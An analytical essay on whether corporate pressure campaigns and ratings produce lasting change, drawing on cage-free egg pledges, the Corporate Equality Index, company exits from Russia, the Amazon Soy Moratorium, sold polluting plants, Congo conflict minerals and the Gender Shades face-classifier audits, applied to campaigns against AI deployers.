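If a campaign group praises a company for refusing to use AI in hiring, the company's investors may read the praise as evidence that it has fallen behind. To avoid this, the group could praise conduct that almost nobody opposes, such as letting rejected applicants ask for a human review. Or it could publish no top grade and only list companies that engage in a practice it opposes, removing them when they stop.

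### Firms that learn the measure

American law schools objected when the magazine U.S. News and World Report began to rank them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed administrators, employers and graduates about the effects, and Sharkey and Bromley summarise the results. Applicants and employers liked the rankings because they made schools easy to compare. The schools needed both groups, so they turned to activities that would raise their rank, even where the benefit to students was less clear.

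A school ranking measures a few proxies for quality, and once the ranking matters, a school can improve those proxies without lying and more easily than it can improve its quality. A scorecard of AI deployers that gives points for having a responsible AI policy will produce more policies, a form of symbolic compliance. The safest things to grade are facts that an outsider can check without the firm's help and that the firm can't change without changing the practice, such as whether the cameras at a particular entrance use facial recognition.

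The ESG ratings that investors use have the same weakness. Bams and Kroft (2023) found that firms can earn high ratings by promising improvements that had still not appeared up to 15 years later. Because socially responsible investors buy the shares of highly rated firms, a firm that inflates its rating can raise money more cheaply, and the investors end up with portfolios less sustainable than the market as a whole. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) distinguishes disclosure, which is how much a firm publishes about its practices, from performance, which is the actual effect of those practices. Some rankings of technology companies mostly score disclosure.

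If a rater depends on a firm's answers, the firm can also stop taking part. Several American companies did this with the Corporate Equality Index, which scores companies on their treatment of gay and transgender staff.

### Raters that disagree

Credible raters often give the same company different grades. Cornaggia and Cornaggia, citing research by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022), name disagreement among ESG ratings as one reason to doubt that firms care about them. A manager can cite the better grade and ignore the worse one.

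Suppose a supermarket scans shoppers' faces but deletes the images within a day, and uses no software in hiring. A privacy group might fail it for the scanning, while a union that looks only at how it treats staff might give it an A. A third group might cover both subjects but give most weight to how long the supermarket keeps images, and give it a B. No group has made a mistake. Their grades differ because they looked at different practices, measured them differently or gave them different weights, and readers can't tell which of these reasons applies from the letter grades alone.

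A firm's grade can also change when the firm hasn't. Refinitiv, a large provider of ESG scores, revised its method in 2020, which changed companies' existing scores. A campaign group that rewrites its criteria every year will struggle to show that any firm has improved.

These problems are a reason to prefer narrow lists to broad grades. A second group can confirm or refute a claim such as "matches faces at 40 of its shops", and two groups that check it properly will agree. But a firm can be absent from one list while doing something equally objectionable that the list doesn't cover. This happened with the retailers that had clean grades for face scanning and later appeared on the list for number-plate cameras.

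### State inspectors and campaign groups

Many of the best results come from state-backed publicity. The legal scholar Yadin describes how widely American agencies shame companies. Besides OSHA's press releases, the health department gives nursing homes one to five stars, and the Environmental Protection Agency assigns colours to factories according to how well they obey the rules. These agencies measure firms against written rules, and many can enter the premises and impose fines. A campaign group usually has to work from the outside, and a firm it names can reply, perhaps correctly, that it has broken no law.

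KLD falls in between. It was a private company with no power over the firms it rated, but it drew partly on pollution figures that firms had to report to the government, with fines for misreporting. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how plants responded to that reporting requirement, with no private rater involved. Larger plants and those close to their company's headquarters improved more. Plants owned by listed companies did worse than those owned by private ones, so a privately owned chain may still be worth targeting.

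AI has almost nothing like the pollution register. No law makes American supermarkets report how many people their cameras misidentified, so a group that grades them has to collect the data itself.

The sizes of the OSHA effects shouldn't go into any forecast for a watchlist, because the 73% and the 210 inspections describe publicity about violations that an inspector had found and fined, among firms that the same inspector could visit next. The pattern of the effects probably carries over better than their sizes. Firms in the same industry and area take notice when one of them gets bad press, and Johnson's results on unions suggest that they worry about their workers' reaction at least as much as the regulator's. Chatterji and Toffel's finding that firms make cheap improvements first involved a private rater, so it needs less adjustment. The spillover to unrated firms needs the most adjustment,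 because it appeared only under heavy regulation.

A campaign group can get closer to the OSHA case by publicising regulators' findings, which are hard to dispute. It can also keep publicising them after an agency stops. The Trump administration discontinued OSHA's press-release policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). A union or local campaign group with access to the inspection records could have kept sending the findings to the same newspapers.

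## Whether pledges last: follow-up over several years

The effect of OSHA's press releases was still visible in the third year, the last that Johnson's figures cover. Companies often give themselves much longer to keep a promise. Outsiders have tracked what companies did over several years in three cases: promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, an index of how companies treat gay and transgender staff, and announcements of withdrawal from Russia.

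### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have pressed food companies for much of the past decade to stop buying eggs from hens in battery cages, which give each bird less room than a sheet of paper. By mid-2025, over 2,700 companies had promised to stop, according to Open Philanthropy's *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* (2025), a newsletter from a foundation that funds such campaigns. The most common deadline was 2025.

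The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 animal groups, reports each year on the pledges whose deadlines have passed. According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a research review for animal advocates, groups check pledges by reading what the company has published, asking its suppliers, or relying on an outside audit. In the table, the 2021 and 2022 figures come from the Open Wing Alliance (2022) and the 2023 figure from the Open Wing Alliance (2023). The next two come from a discussion of the 2025 report under a post by Betts (2025), and the last comes from Faunalytics.

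| Date of check | Pledges due by the end of | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 2020 | 85% |
| April 2022 | 2021 | 88% |
| Spring 2023 | 2022 | 89% |
| April 2024 | 2023 | 89% |
| July 2025 | 2024 | 92% |
| February 2026 | 2025 | 64% |

The global fulfillment rate for cage-free egg pledges dropped by 28 points in the six months after August 2025. In *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, published that month, Sarfas (2025) had called the figures "a track record that bodes well" for the pledges still to come.

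The drop is steeper than it looks, because the 64% includes all the older pledges. The 2025 report covered 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* (2025), and Faunalytics puts the fulfilment rate for that group at 93% by February 2026. That is about 1,070 companies. Another 1,000 or more pledges fell due in 2025. For the combined rate to be 64%, companies must have fulfilled only about a third of those by February 2026. (The two sources may count slightly differently, so the third is approximate.)

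Companies that chose early deadlines were probably the ones that found the change easy. A reader of Betts's post also pointed out that the rate counts companies instead of hens, so it overstates progress if the biggest buyers are the slowest. In 2025, several of the biggest buyers were among the slowest. Walmart backed out first, saying that its customers and suppliers had not kept pace, and Kroger and Target followed.

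Companies that report nothing account for much of the shortfall. In the 2023 report, 89% of the pledges then due were fulfilled, 4% came from companies that reported progress but hadn't finished, and 7% came from companies that reported nothing. Trackers count these silent companies as having failed, though some may have kept their pledges without reporting it. A separate tracker, described by Compassion in World Farming (2024), followed 715 pledges by 444 companies. Companies had reported on 71% of the pledges, and those were on average 75% complete. If companies had made no progress on the rest, the overall average would be about 54%. Open Philanthropy noted in an earlier newsletter that reporting and progress are correlated and probably encourage each other.

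Companies were much less likely to keep harder promises. The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies to change five things about the chickens they buy for meat, including a switch to slower-growing breeds, which cost more to raise. By February 2026 companies had met 6% of the commitments due by 2025, and 76% of the companies had not publicly reported any progress.

When a deadline passed, companies rarely announced that they had broken a promise. Albertsons and Marriott kept publishing their progress but removed the pledge to reach 100% cage-free eggs. Target committed in 2016 to cage-free eggs "pending available supply" and later called this a goal. The grocery group Ahold Delhaize postponed its deadline from 2025 to 2032, then recommitted to 2032 after a campaign. The campaigners seem to have won a firmer promise but not an earlier date.

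Other companies kept their pledges only where it was easier. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a November press release from advocates on LiveNews.co.nz, lists ten multinationals that had pledged to use cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 but hadn't confirmed meeting the pledge in Asia. IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels complied, but none in Greater China did. Kraft Heinz now commits only to North America and Europe. Unilever, which the Open Wing Alliance had praised in its 2025 report, reached 100% in Europe and North America but reported 7% for Asia and Oceania in 2023. It has said it will end its global commitment, and is now one of six companies in The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs*, a petition against brands that are "walking away" from their pledges.

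Even so, the share of hens living cage-free rose between 2015 and 2025 from about 13% to 45% in the United States, from 44% to 62% in Europe and from 50% to 82% in Britain, according to Open Philanthropy. New laws caused some of this increase. To separate the effect of pledges from that of laws, *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* used data on 44 countries over 13 years and controlled for legislation and bird flu. Each additional pledge in a country was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.06, according to Rethink Priorities, the research group that published the work. At that rate, a hundred pledges would add about 3.5 points.

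Companies may also pledge more readily where cage-free eggs are already common, which would make pledges look more effective than they are. The researchers tested for this by using pressure campaigns as an outside source of variation in pledges. The test is sound only if campaigns change farms through pledges alone, but the groups running them often also lobby governments and talk to farmers. Still, this is better evidence than any fulfilment rate because it measures how hens are housed instead of what companies publish.

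### The Corporate Equality Index

The Human Rights Campaign (HRC), an American gay and transgender rights organisation, has scored companies on their workplace policies since 2002, according to Parisi (2026), a reporter for the trade publication HR Brew. A company can earn up to 100 points for non-discrimination rules, equal benefits, an inclusive culture and social responsibility. The 2026 edition covered 1,450 businesses.

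Opponents thought that companies took part out of fear. The Heritage Foundation's *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat* likens the index to a protection racket, much as Baron and Diermeier compared activism in general to extortion. In 2024 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck began using the campaigners' method against them, naming companies with diversity programmes to their more conservative customers. The farm-supplies chain Tractor Supply, an early target, stopped sending data to HRC and dropped its diversity goals.

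Most companies stayed at first, but the number of Fortune 500 companies taking part fell from 377 to 131 in the 2026 edition. A researcher at the conservative group 1792 Exchange told Fox News (2026) that participation had levelled off in 2025 and that this was its first double-digit fall. Between the two editions, the Trump administration had ordered federal contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes. According to HRC, many of the companies that left hold federal contracts (Hotspots Magazine, 2026). The timing suggests that the government frightened more companies than Starbuck did, though each probably made the other more effective.

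Companies that leave the index have not necessarily dropped the policies it measures. HRC compared the two years and found that companies had kept or extended these policies, with no decline on any criterion. HRD's *DEI goes dark* therefore interprets the fall in participation as companies disclosing less, rather than becoming less inclusive.

That may be right, but HRC's comparison can't establish it, because the companies most likely to have dropped a policy are also the most likely to have stopped reporting. Suppose 90 of 100 rated companies have a policy. Sixty companies then leave the index, and 30 of them scrap the policy. The 40 that stay all have it. The index would show the policy's share rising from 90% to 100%, when only 60% of the original 100 companies still had it. The Fortune 500 companies that stayed do look unusually committed, since 108 of the 131 scored 100.

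The number of businesses in the index hardly changed, so if HRC counted participants the same way in both years, more than 200 others must have replaced the large companies that left. HRC's announcement, *New HRC Foundation Research Underscores Strength and Strain of Moment* (Todd, 2026), includes survey answers from staff at organisations that had scaled back their diversity efforts, but nobody seems to know how many of the 246 companies that left had scaled back theirs.

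### Companies that promised to leave Russia

Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, researchers at Yale's School of Management were publishing a list of which companies were leaving Russia and which were staying. They later sorted the companies into five categories with school grades, including A for withdrawal and D for "buying time". Sonnenfeld and Tian (2022), in *A widely shared list of U.S. companies leaving and staying in Russia*, wrote that the list helped chief executives "persuade their anxious, controversy-averse boards" to leave. They ran the list, so they are not neutral judges of its effect. Sanctions, blocked payments and public horror at the war were also pushing companies to leave.

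By July 2023, Yale counted 1,028 companies as fully leaving Russia. According to the Yale Chief Executive Leadership Institute's *Companies Failing to Keep Promises to Leave Russia*, the overwhelming majority had kept their word and only a "small handful" had backtracked. One of these was WeWork, which Yale cut from an A to a D because customers could still book its Russian offices.

Journalists who looked at company accounts were more skeptical. Morokhin (2022) studied more than 60 large foreign investors for Novaya Gazeta Europe and found that few had completely withdrawn from Russia. He described the Yale list as a compilation of companies' statements. Three years into the war, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) classed about half of the remaining American investors as "waiting silently" and the other half as "promising to leave but not leaving".

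The most complete count of finished exits comes from the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics. It has an obvious interest in seeing companies go, but it counts a company as having exited only when the withdrawal is complete. The July 2026 figures from KSE Institute (2026) are:

| Status in Russia | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still operating | 2,362 | 55% |
| Curtailed operations | 1,373 | 32% |
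| Completed exit | 565 | 13% |

Even if all 565 completed exits were on Yale's list of 1,028, only about 55% of the companies that Yale had counted as fully leaving would have finished three years later. Differences in definition explain part of the gap. A firm that only exported to Russia can stop overnight and may have no business there to sell or wind up, so it might stay in the "curtailed" row for good. The definitions also changed in February 2024, when the institute merged the companies it had listed as waiting into those that were staying, reasoning that two years was long enough to leave.

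Exits have also slowed. Eighty companies left in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *80 Companies Exit Russia in 2025*, and the institute's total grew by only 18 in the first half of 2026.

Many of the businesses kept running under new owners. Citigroup sold its Russian bank to the Russian investment firm Renaissance Capital. McDonald's sold its restaurants in 2022 to a local franchisee, who reopened them under another name, but kept an option to buy them back within 15 years. Heineken, one of the companies Yale downgraded for backtracking, sold its breweries to a Russian packaging and cosmetics group for one euro in August 2023. Other companies liquidated, and the Russian state seized the assets of some that had waited. The return of companies to Russia has mostly been a matter of speculation. An analyst told Novaya Gazeta Europe that it made no sense for carmakers to resume production in Russia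 in the current economy, since "profit does not make up for instability".

### Why some changes held

The concession rule says that a firm gives in when the cost of changing is less than the damage it expects from refusing. A similar rule covers going back. Let b be what the firm would gain by returning to its old practice, k the one-off cost of switching back, and pD the damage it expects if it does. It goes back if

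b > k + pD.

Campaigners affect pD, which shrinks as attention fades. A change therefore usually lasts ten years only if k is large, b is small, or someone keeps pD up.

A change is harder to reverse once companies or their suppliers have invested in it. At a 2024 trade fair, almost all the makers of hen housing that Open Philanthropy's Lewis Bollard asked had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. In 2021, American egg producers stopped reporting plans for new caged farms, according to The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026). Once farmers have built cage-free barns, the hens stay out of cages even if a supermarket loses interest. But investment also makes it harder to reverse choices that campaigners oppose. Canada's farmers invested in "enriched" cages, which are somewhat larger, and only 18% of Canadian hens are cage-free. Every major Canadian grocer pledged in 2016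 to go cage-free by the end of 2025, but two months before the deadline none had done so, according to Mercy For Animals (2025). Some companies stayed in Russia because they couldn't sell their factories at a decent price, and those that did sell would have found it expensive to return. Answering the Human Rights Campaign's survey requires no investment, and two-thirds of the large companies stopped answering it within a year.

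Hardly any of these promises were contracts. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's newsletter said courts would probably not enforce Target's egg pledge because nobody had given Target anything in exchange for it. The lack of contracts also makes it harder for companies that intend to keep their pledges to do so. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* reports that franchised hotels lag 20 to 50 points behind hotels that the same brands manage directly, because franchisees choose their own suppliers. In Russia, by contrast, a signed sale separates a finished exit from an announced one, although a buy-back option makes the sale less final. For the index, contracts made companies' commitments less likely to last, since the federal government was a customer that many companies couldn't risk losing. Garment unions addressed the lack of enforceable promises with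 binding agreements, but no group in these three cases had one.

Laws do more than contracts to make pledges last, as long as they continue to support what campaigners want. Open Philanthropy found that Target charged $1.70 more for cage-free eggs than for caged ones in Chicago. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, cage-free eggs cost $2.99, the same as caged eggs in Chicago. A ban removes the advantage of going back to caged eggs, so b is close to zero. But laws can be delayed or repealed. In 2025 Arizona's governor delayed that state's ban by seven years, and the American agriculture secretary was urging Congress to abolish all such bans. In the case of the index, the law turned against the campaigners within months. In Russia, sanctions pushed companies to leave while the government made it slow and costly to sell their businesses there, which may be why so many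 only partly left.

Continued checking seems to be necessary for most promises but isn't enough to make companies keep them. Groups tracked the egg pledges for years, yet most of those due in 2025 weren't met on time. Campaigners did use the tracking to choose which companies to press next, which is how Ahold Delhaize came to recommit. In Russia, exits have slowed to about three a month despite careful counting. HRC's index has a different weakness. It depended heavily on companies to fill in its survey, so its information got worse just when companies were most tempted to backslide. The KSE Institute can keep counting whether or not a company cooperates.

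Pledges held up worst where they met organised opposition. Few people campaign against a supermarket for selling cage-free eggs, so the main obstacles were companies' own budgets and, later, politicians. Companies that left Russia faced no boycott in the West, although the Russian government could punish them. Participation in the index collapsed when it faced both an activist campaign and a hostile government. Companies that had joined mainly to avoid bad publicity had little reason to stay once staying also brought bad publicity.

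For a shop that has switched off facial recognition, k, the cost of reversing the change, is almost nothing, because the cameras are still installed and the vendor would be glad to have the business back. If the software would save the shop $2 million over five years, campaigners would have to keep the expected damage from switching it back on near $2 million for all five years, or get a law passed. They would face opposition from shop workers' groups, police forces and vendors, who can point to violent thefts. A change that removes equipment or ends a vendor's contract should last longer than one that only turns a feature off, and outsiders could check it without asking the company.

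## Whether harm moves: new farmland, sold plants and changed buyers

A shop that takes out its cameras for good reduces harm overall only if the scanning doesn't start up somewhere else. A harmful practice can move to another place, as when a farmer who can't sell soy from cleared rainforest clears savanna instead. A firm can sell the offending asset to an owner nobody is watching. Customers can switch to a supplier that no campaign has named, as American cities have done by replacing one camera vendor with another. Or a firm can swap one harmful practice for another, such as by replacing face matching with number plate scanning.

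The measure of what a campaign achieves is

net effect = reduction at the target − increase elsewhere.

If a campaign cuts harm at the target by 100 units and harm elsewhere rises by 40, the net reduction is 60 units. The displacement rate is the increase elsewhere divided by the reduction at the target, here 40%.

Only increases that the campaign caused count as displacement. If 25 of those 40 units would have appeared anyway because the industry was growing, displacement is 15% and the net effect is 85. Harm at other firms can also fall. OSHA's press releases led nearby firms to fix their own hazards, so the total benefit was larger than the change at the named firm.

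### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of the Amazon rainforest. By July two associations of Brazilian soy traders, whose members bought about 90% of the region's soy, had promised not to buy soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land. The ban was meant to last two years, but the traders kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely.

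The traders enforced it with a list of farms that had broken the rule, which they had to check before buying. To make the list, a working group of traders, campaign groups and government agencies had soy fields mapped by satellite each year and compared the maps with the government's record of recent clearing. It then used the public land registry to identify the farms.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, estimated the effect with a triple difference, the method that Bossavie and colleagues used for garment workers in Bangladesh. They compared the Amazon with the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna region that the ban didn't cover, before and after 2006. They also compared land that suits soy with land that doesn't, because a ban on buying soy should matter mainly on land that suits it, whereas tougher policing throughout the Amazon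 would have affected both.

The moratorium cut the yearly rate of clearing on suitable land by 0.66 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.32 either way. Over ten years, this spared 18,000 square kilometres of forest, with a range of 9,000 to 27,000, and made clearing 35% lower than it would otherwise have been. Clearing on this land was already falling before 2006, and the moratorium accounts for only about a quarter of the fall.

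It also worked only where somebody was checking. The rate fell by about 1.5 points in places that the working group monitored and where farms were in the land registry, but didn't detectably fall where neither was true.

Heilmayr and colleagues then looked for displacement. If farmers had moved their clearing into the Cerrado, the parts near the border should have lost more forest than the distant parts, but they didn't. Clearing also didn't rise in areas of the Amazon that the working group left unmonitored, or for purposes other than soy on the soy farms. These tests would miss displacement that spread evenly across the Cerrado or went further away, which Heilmayr and colleagues said they couldn't rule out.

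Moffette and Gibbs's *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon* also compared places by their distance from the border, but it measured soy and cattle as well as clearing. Soy production moved into the less regulated region, mainly onto existing pasture. Most of the harm did not move with it, because that pasture had been cleared years before. Three years after the soy ban, meatpackers agreed not to buy cattle from recently cleared Amazon land, and the spillovers from that agreement increased deforestation. A study's result can therefore depend on whether it measures the activity or the harm.

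The highest estimates include effects on the wider soy market. Buyers who avoid one region's soy increase demand for soy from everywhere else, and comparing land on either side of a border can't detect that. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, found that clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 43 to 50% of the forest saved by existing and proposed policies of this kind. Clearing abroad offset less than 3%, because the foreign production that replaced Brazilian soy used existing American farmland. Applied to the 18,000 square kilometres, those rates would leave a net saving of roughly 9,000 to 10,000, though this is only a rough guide because they also cover policies that companies had not yet adopted.

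An earlier study, described in Mongabay's *Saving the Amazon has come at the cost of Cerrado deforestation* (2018), also linked the fall in Amazon clearing to the rise in the Cerrado. On the best reading of the evidence, little clearing moved to nearby land and perhaps a good deal moved elsewhere through the national market, but forests still clearly gained.

### How the soy pact ended

Soy farmers resented the moratorium because it was stricter than the law, which lets a landowner in the Amazon clear 20% of a property. Mato Grosso and other soy-growing states passed laws that took tax breaks away from companies whose environmental rules went further than the law required. Brazil's competition regulator also investigated the traders as a possible cartel. In September 2025 it ordered them to suspend the pact from 1 January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Amazon Soy Moratorium*.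 The traders' main association withdrew in early January, as Dialogue Earth reported, and most companies left.

In August the Supreme Court ruled that both the pact and the state laws that had made it expensive were constitutional. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, noted that the association welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. The court also closed the competition case, according to O Tempo's *STF extingue processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça e Cade* (2026). In the rule for when firms reverse a change, the states had raised b, the gain from returning to the old practice, by the value of the tax breaks.

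Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) projected in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that ending the pact would lead to the loss of 14,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, with a margin of error of about 6,700. WWF, a conservation group that had helped to run the moratorium, funded the work.

So far the forest figures don't show that harm has moved. Brazil cleared about 3,300 square kilometres of the Amazon in the year to July 2026, the least since records began in 1988, according to Ritchie's *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (2026). *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica* (2026), an announcement from Brazil's space research institute, INPE, puts the fall at 41.8% in the Amazon and 23.8% in the Cerrado. Ritchie found no sign that clearing had been pushed from one region to the other.

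These figures are good news for the forest, but they are little evidence about the effect of the moratorium. The traders left halfway through that year, and farmers need time to clear land and plant it. The government was also cracking down on clearing in general. Displacement is still possible even though clearing fell in both regions, since it might have fallen further in the Cerrado otherwise. If the projection is right, the loss will average 1,400 square kilometres a year, more than 40% of the current total, so it should become visible within a few years unless enforcement gets even tougher.

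### Polluting plants and their new owners

A company can remove a dirty factory from its own accounts by selling it, whereas a cleared field stays in the satellite record even if the farmer sells it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied American industrial plants that companies sell under environmental pressure. They used Environmental Protection Agency data to follow the plants after the sale, according to Gies College of Business (2025), where Xu teaches.

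Companies tended to sell polluting plants after an environmental incident brought them bad publicity or legal risk. Neither the plants' total pollution nor their pollution relative to output fell after the sale. The sellers then highlighted their green policies in calls with investors. Their ESG ratings rose and their compliance costs fell, and they earned higher returns when they sold dirtier plants.

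*Sustainability or Greenwashing* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes the typical buyer as a privately held company with no ESG rating and no record of incidents. The buyer also tended to be a supplier, customer or joint-venture partner of the seller, so a company could sell a plant and keep buying what the plant made.

Ordinary asset sales, unrelated to pressure, are unlikely to explain the pattern. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Duchin and colleagues reported that most of their findings held only for polluting plants, not clean ones.

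Selling a plant could help its neighbours if the buyer is better at controlling pollution and cleans it up. *Environmental Performance and the Market for Corporate Assets* (Berchicci, Dowell and King, 2017) explored this transfer of specialised skills between owners. But most of the buyers that Duchin and colleagues found faced weaker pressure than the sellers, so they had less reason to spend money on filters.

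Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes a year, 60 of them from one plant, and sells that plant to a buyer that runs it the same way. The company's emissions fall by 60%, but the plant still emits 60 tonnes and the air around it is no cleaner. Displacement is 100% and the net effect is zero. A campaign group that grades companies on their total emissions would count the sale as a success, and a study of the grades would make the same mistake unless it accounted for plants that changed hands. The same caution applies to the research on KLD's ratings, which also measured pollution firm by firm.

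### Minerals from eastern Congo

Campaigners against conflict minerals won a law, and part of the harm changed form. In the 2000s, American groups such as the Enough Project told buyers of phones and laptops that the metals inside them funded militias in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Congress responded in 2010 with Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act, which requires companies listed in the United States to find out whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from Congo or its neighbours, and to report on it.

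The law still allowed companies to buy Congolese minerals, but many avoided the region because tracing ore through dozens of middlemen was difficult. Congo's president had also suspended small-scale mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Miners who dug by hand lost much of their income and had few other ways to earn a living.

Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, compared infants born before and after the law, in villages near the affected mines and in villages further away. They estimated that the law raised the probability of an infant dying near those mines by at least 143%, and found some evidence that mothers were getting less health care for their babies. Because few infants die in any one village, the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

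The effect on violence was the opposite of what campaigners wanted. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that armed groups looted civilians more after the law, and that their battles shifted towards gold-mining areas. The law covers gold too, but gold is easy to smuggle because a small amount is worth a lot. A militia that taxes a tin mine has some reason to keep the miners alive and working. When the mine stops bringing in money, looting civilians becomes the militia's next best source of income.

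Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More Legislation, More Violence?*, also found that the law had backfired. In a territory with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%, compared with the average before the law.

The Enough Project disagreed, reporting in 2014 that armed groups had left most of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that surveyors had visited. Both accounts can be true, because the surveyors counted armed men at the mines, while the economists counted attacks across whole territories. If a militia left a mine and started looting on the road, the surveyors would count fewer armed men and the economists would count more attacks.

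It's still hard to say how much of the damage the American law caused. The Congolese president's ban hit the same mines within months of the law, and a new rebellion, the M23, broke out in the east in 2012. Comparing mining areas with other areas accounts for shocks that affected the whole region equally, but the rebellion affected some areas more than others. A displacement rate wouldn't make sense here either, because looted houses and taxes on tin can't be measured in the same unit.

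### When less of the harm moves

The soy ban covered about 90% of the trade from the start, so a farmer with banned soy had few buyers left. In the Cerrado, companies make their own promises, and many make none. Cammelli, Carlson and Garrett estimated that this leaves more than half of the soy-suitable forest there outside any commitment. Rausch and colleagues now fear the same outcome in the Amazon. Most traders that left the pact kept some policy of their own, but soy from cleared land could flow to the companies with the weakest rules while the stricter ones sell clean soy to European customers who ask for it, and each company's own record might still look fine.

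Soy farmers could also expand onto the 97,000 or more square kilometres of the Amazon that had been cleared before the cut-off date, and the region's soy area more than tripled with very little direct clearing. Congolese miners and the workers at the Indonesian shoe plants that closed had no such alternative. A demand that leaves the target a cheap and harmless way to carry on its business will probably displace less harm than one that shuts something down.

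Whether harm moves also depends on the cost of moving. Soy grows well only in certain places, and a factory takes years to build, which may be why companies under pressure sold their plants to new owners instead of rebuilding them elsewhere. Software costs almost nothing to move, so the main protection for AI is to cover most of the likely buyers at once, or to make sure someone is also watching the next buyer.

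Displacement might help campaigners somewhat when a shop removes its cameras. In the Foodstuffs South Island trial, incidents rose at nearby stores, which gave those stores a reason to want cameras of their own. If thieves really had moved, a shop that took its cameras out would draw some of them back and weaken its neighbours' case for installing any. But the neighbours might equally conclude that cameras work.

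### Why studies of single firms miss it

A researcher who studies only the target has data on the reduction but none on any increase elsewhere. Adding a few rivals doesn't help much, because displaced harm usually spreads thinly. Suppose the target cuts its harm by 100 units, but 40 of those units move to 200 other firms that each cause about 50. Each firm's harm rises by 0.2 units, or 0.4%. If a firm's harm normally varies by 10% from year to year, a study of five or ten rivals could not detect that rise, and the researcher would report a net reduction of 100 units when the true figure is 60.

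Monitors can address this by measuring a place or a market instead of a firm. Satellites recorded every cleared patch of the Amazon whoever owned it, and the Environmental Protection Agency's data continued to cover a plant after it was sold. For facial recognition, the nearest equivalent would be a yearly count of all the shops that use it in a town, or of all the sites that a vendor serves. If a supermarket took the cameras out of 40 shops and the vendor added 30 sites elsewhere, monitors would have to estimate how many of the 30 would have signed up anyway. If 10 would have, the other 20 would mean that half of the harm had moved to other sites.

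## Tests and rankings of AI companies before and after publication

When a developer fixes a fault in its model, the fix usually reaches every organization that uses it, so the harm is unlikely to move elsewhere. Developers are also few and well known. Outsiders have therefore tested and ranked them more thoroughly than they have deployers, and several have later checked what changed.

### Gender Shades and the re-test

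In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018) named the companies tested, which were Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and nearly half of the faces had darker skin. Microsoft's software labeled about 94% of all the faces correctly but misclassified about a fifth of the women with darker skin. The other two products misclassified more than a third of those women.

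*Gender Shades* tested software from Microsoft and IBM partly because of their large market shares, and from Face++ to see whether software made in Asia behaved differently. The researchers sent the companies a version of the paper without company names in December 2017 and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software about two months after getting the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months.

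In August 2018, Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same photographs through the new versions. They also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product got wrong. (Some of the 2018 figures come from subtracting the published improvement from the 2017 figure.)

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
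|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| IBM (named) | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon (not named) | no test | 31.4 | no test | 0.0 | no test | 8.7 |
| Kairos (not named) | no test | 22.5 | no test | 0.0 | no test | 6.6 |

The named companies improved most on the group their software had served worst. Microsoft's remaining 1.5% error rate for that group is about four women out of 270. Amazon and Kairos had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies in 2017.

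This is not a controlled comparison, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Kairos had misclassified 40% of darker-skinned women that year, it would have improved by about as much as IBM did. Kairos had also responded publicly to the audit, which is why Buolamwini and Raji included it, so the audit may have changed its software too. Better evidence that the audit worked is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions.

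The change probably cost the companies little, so c in the concession rule was small and may even have been negative. The companies' announcements suggest that they mostly trained the software on more varied photographs, which made it more accurate overall and so easier to sell.

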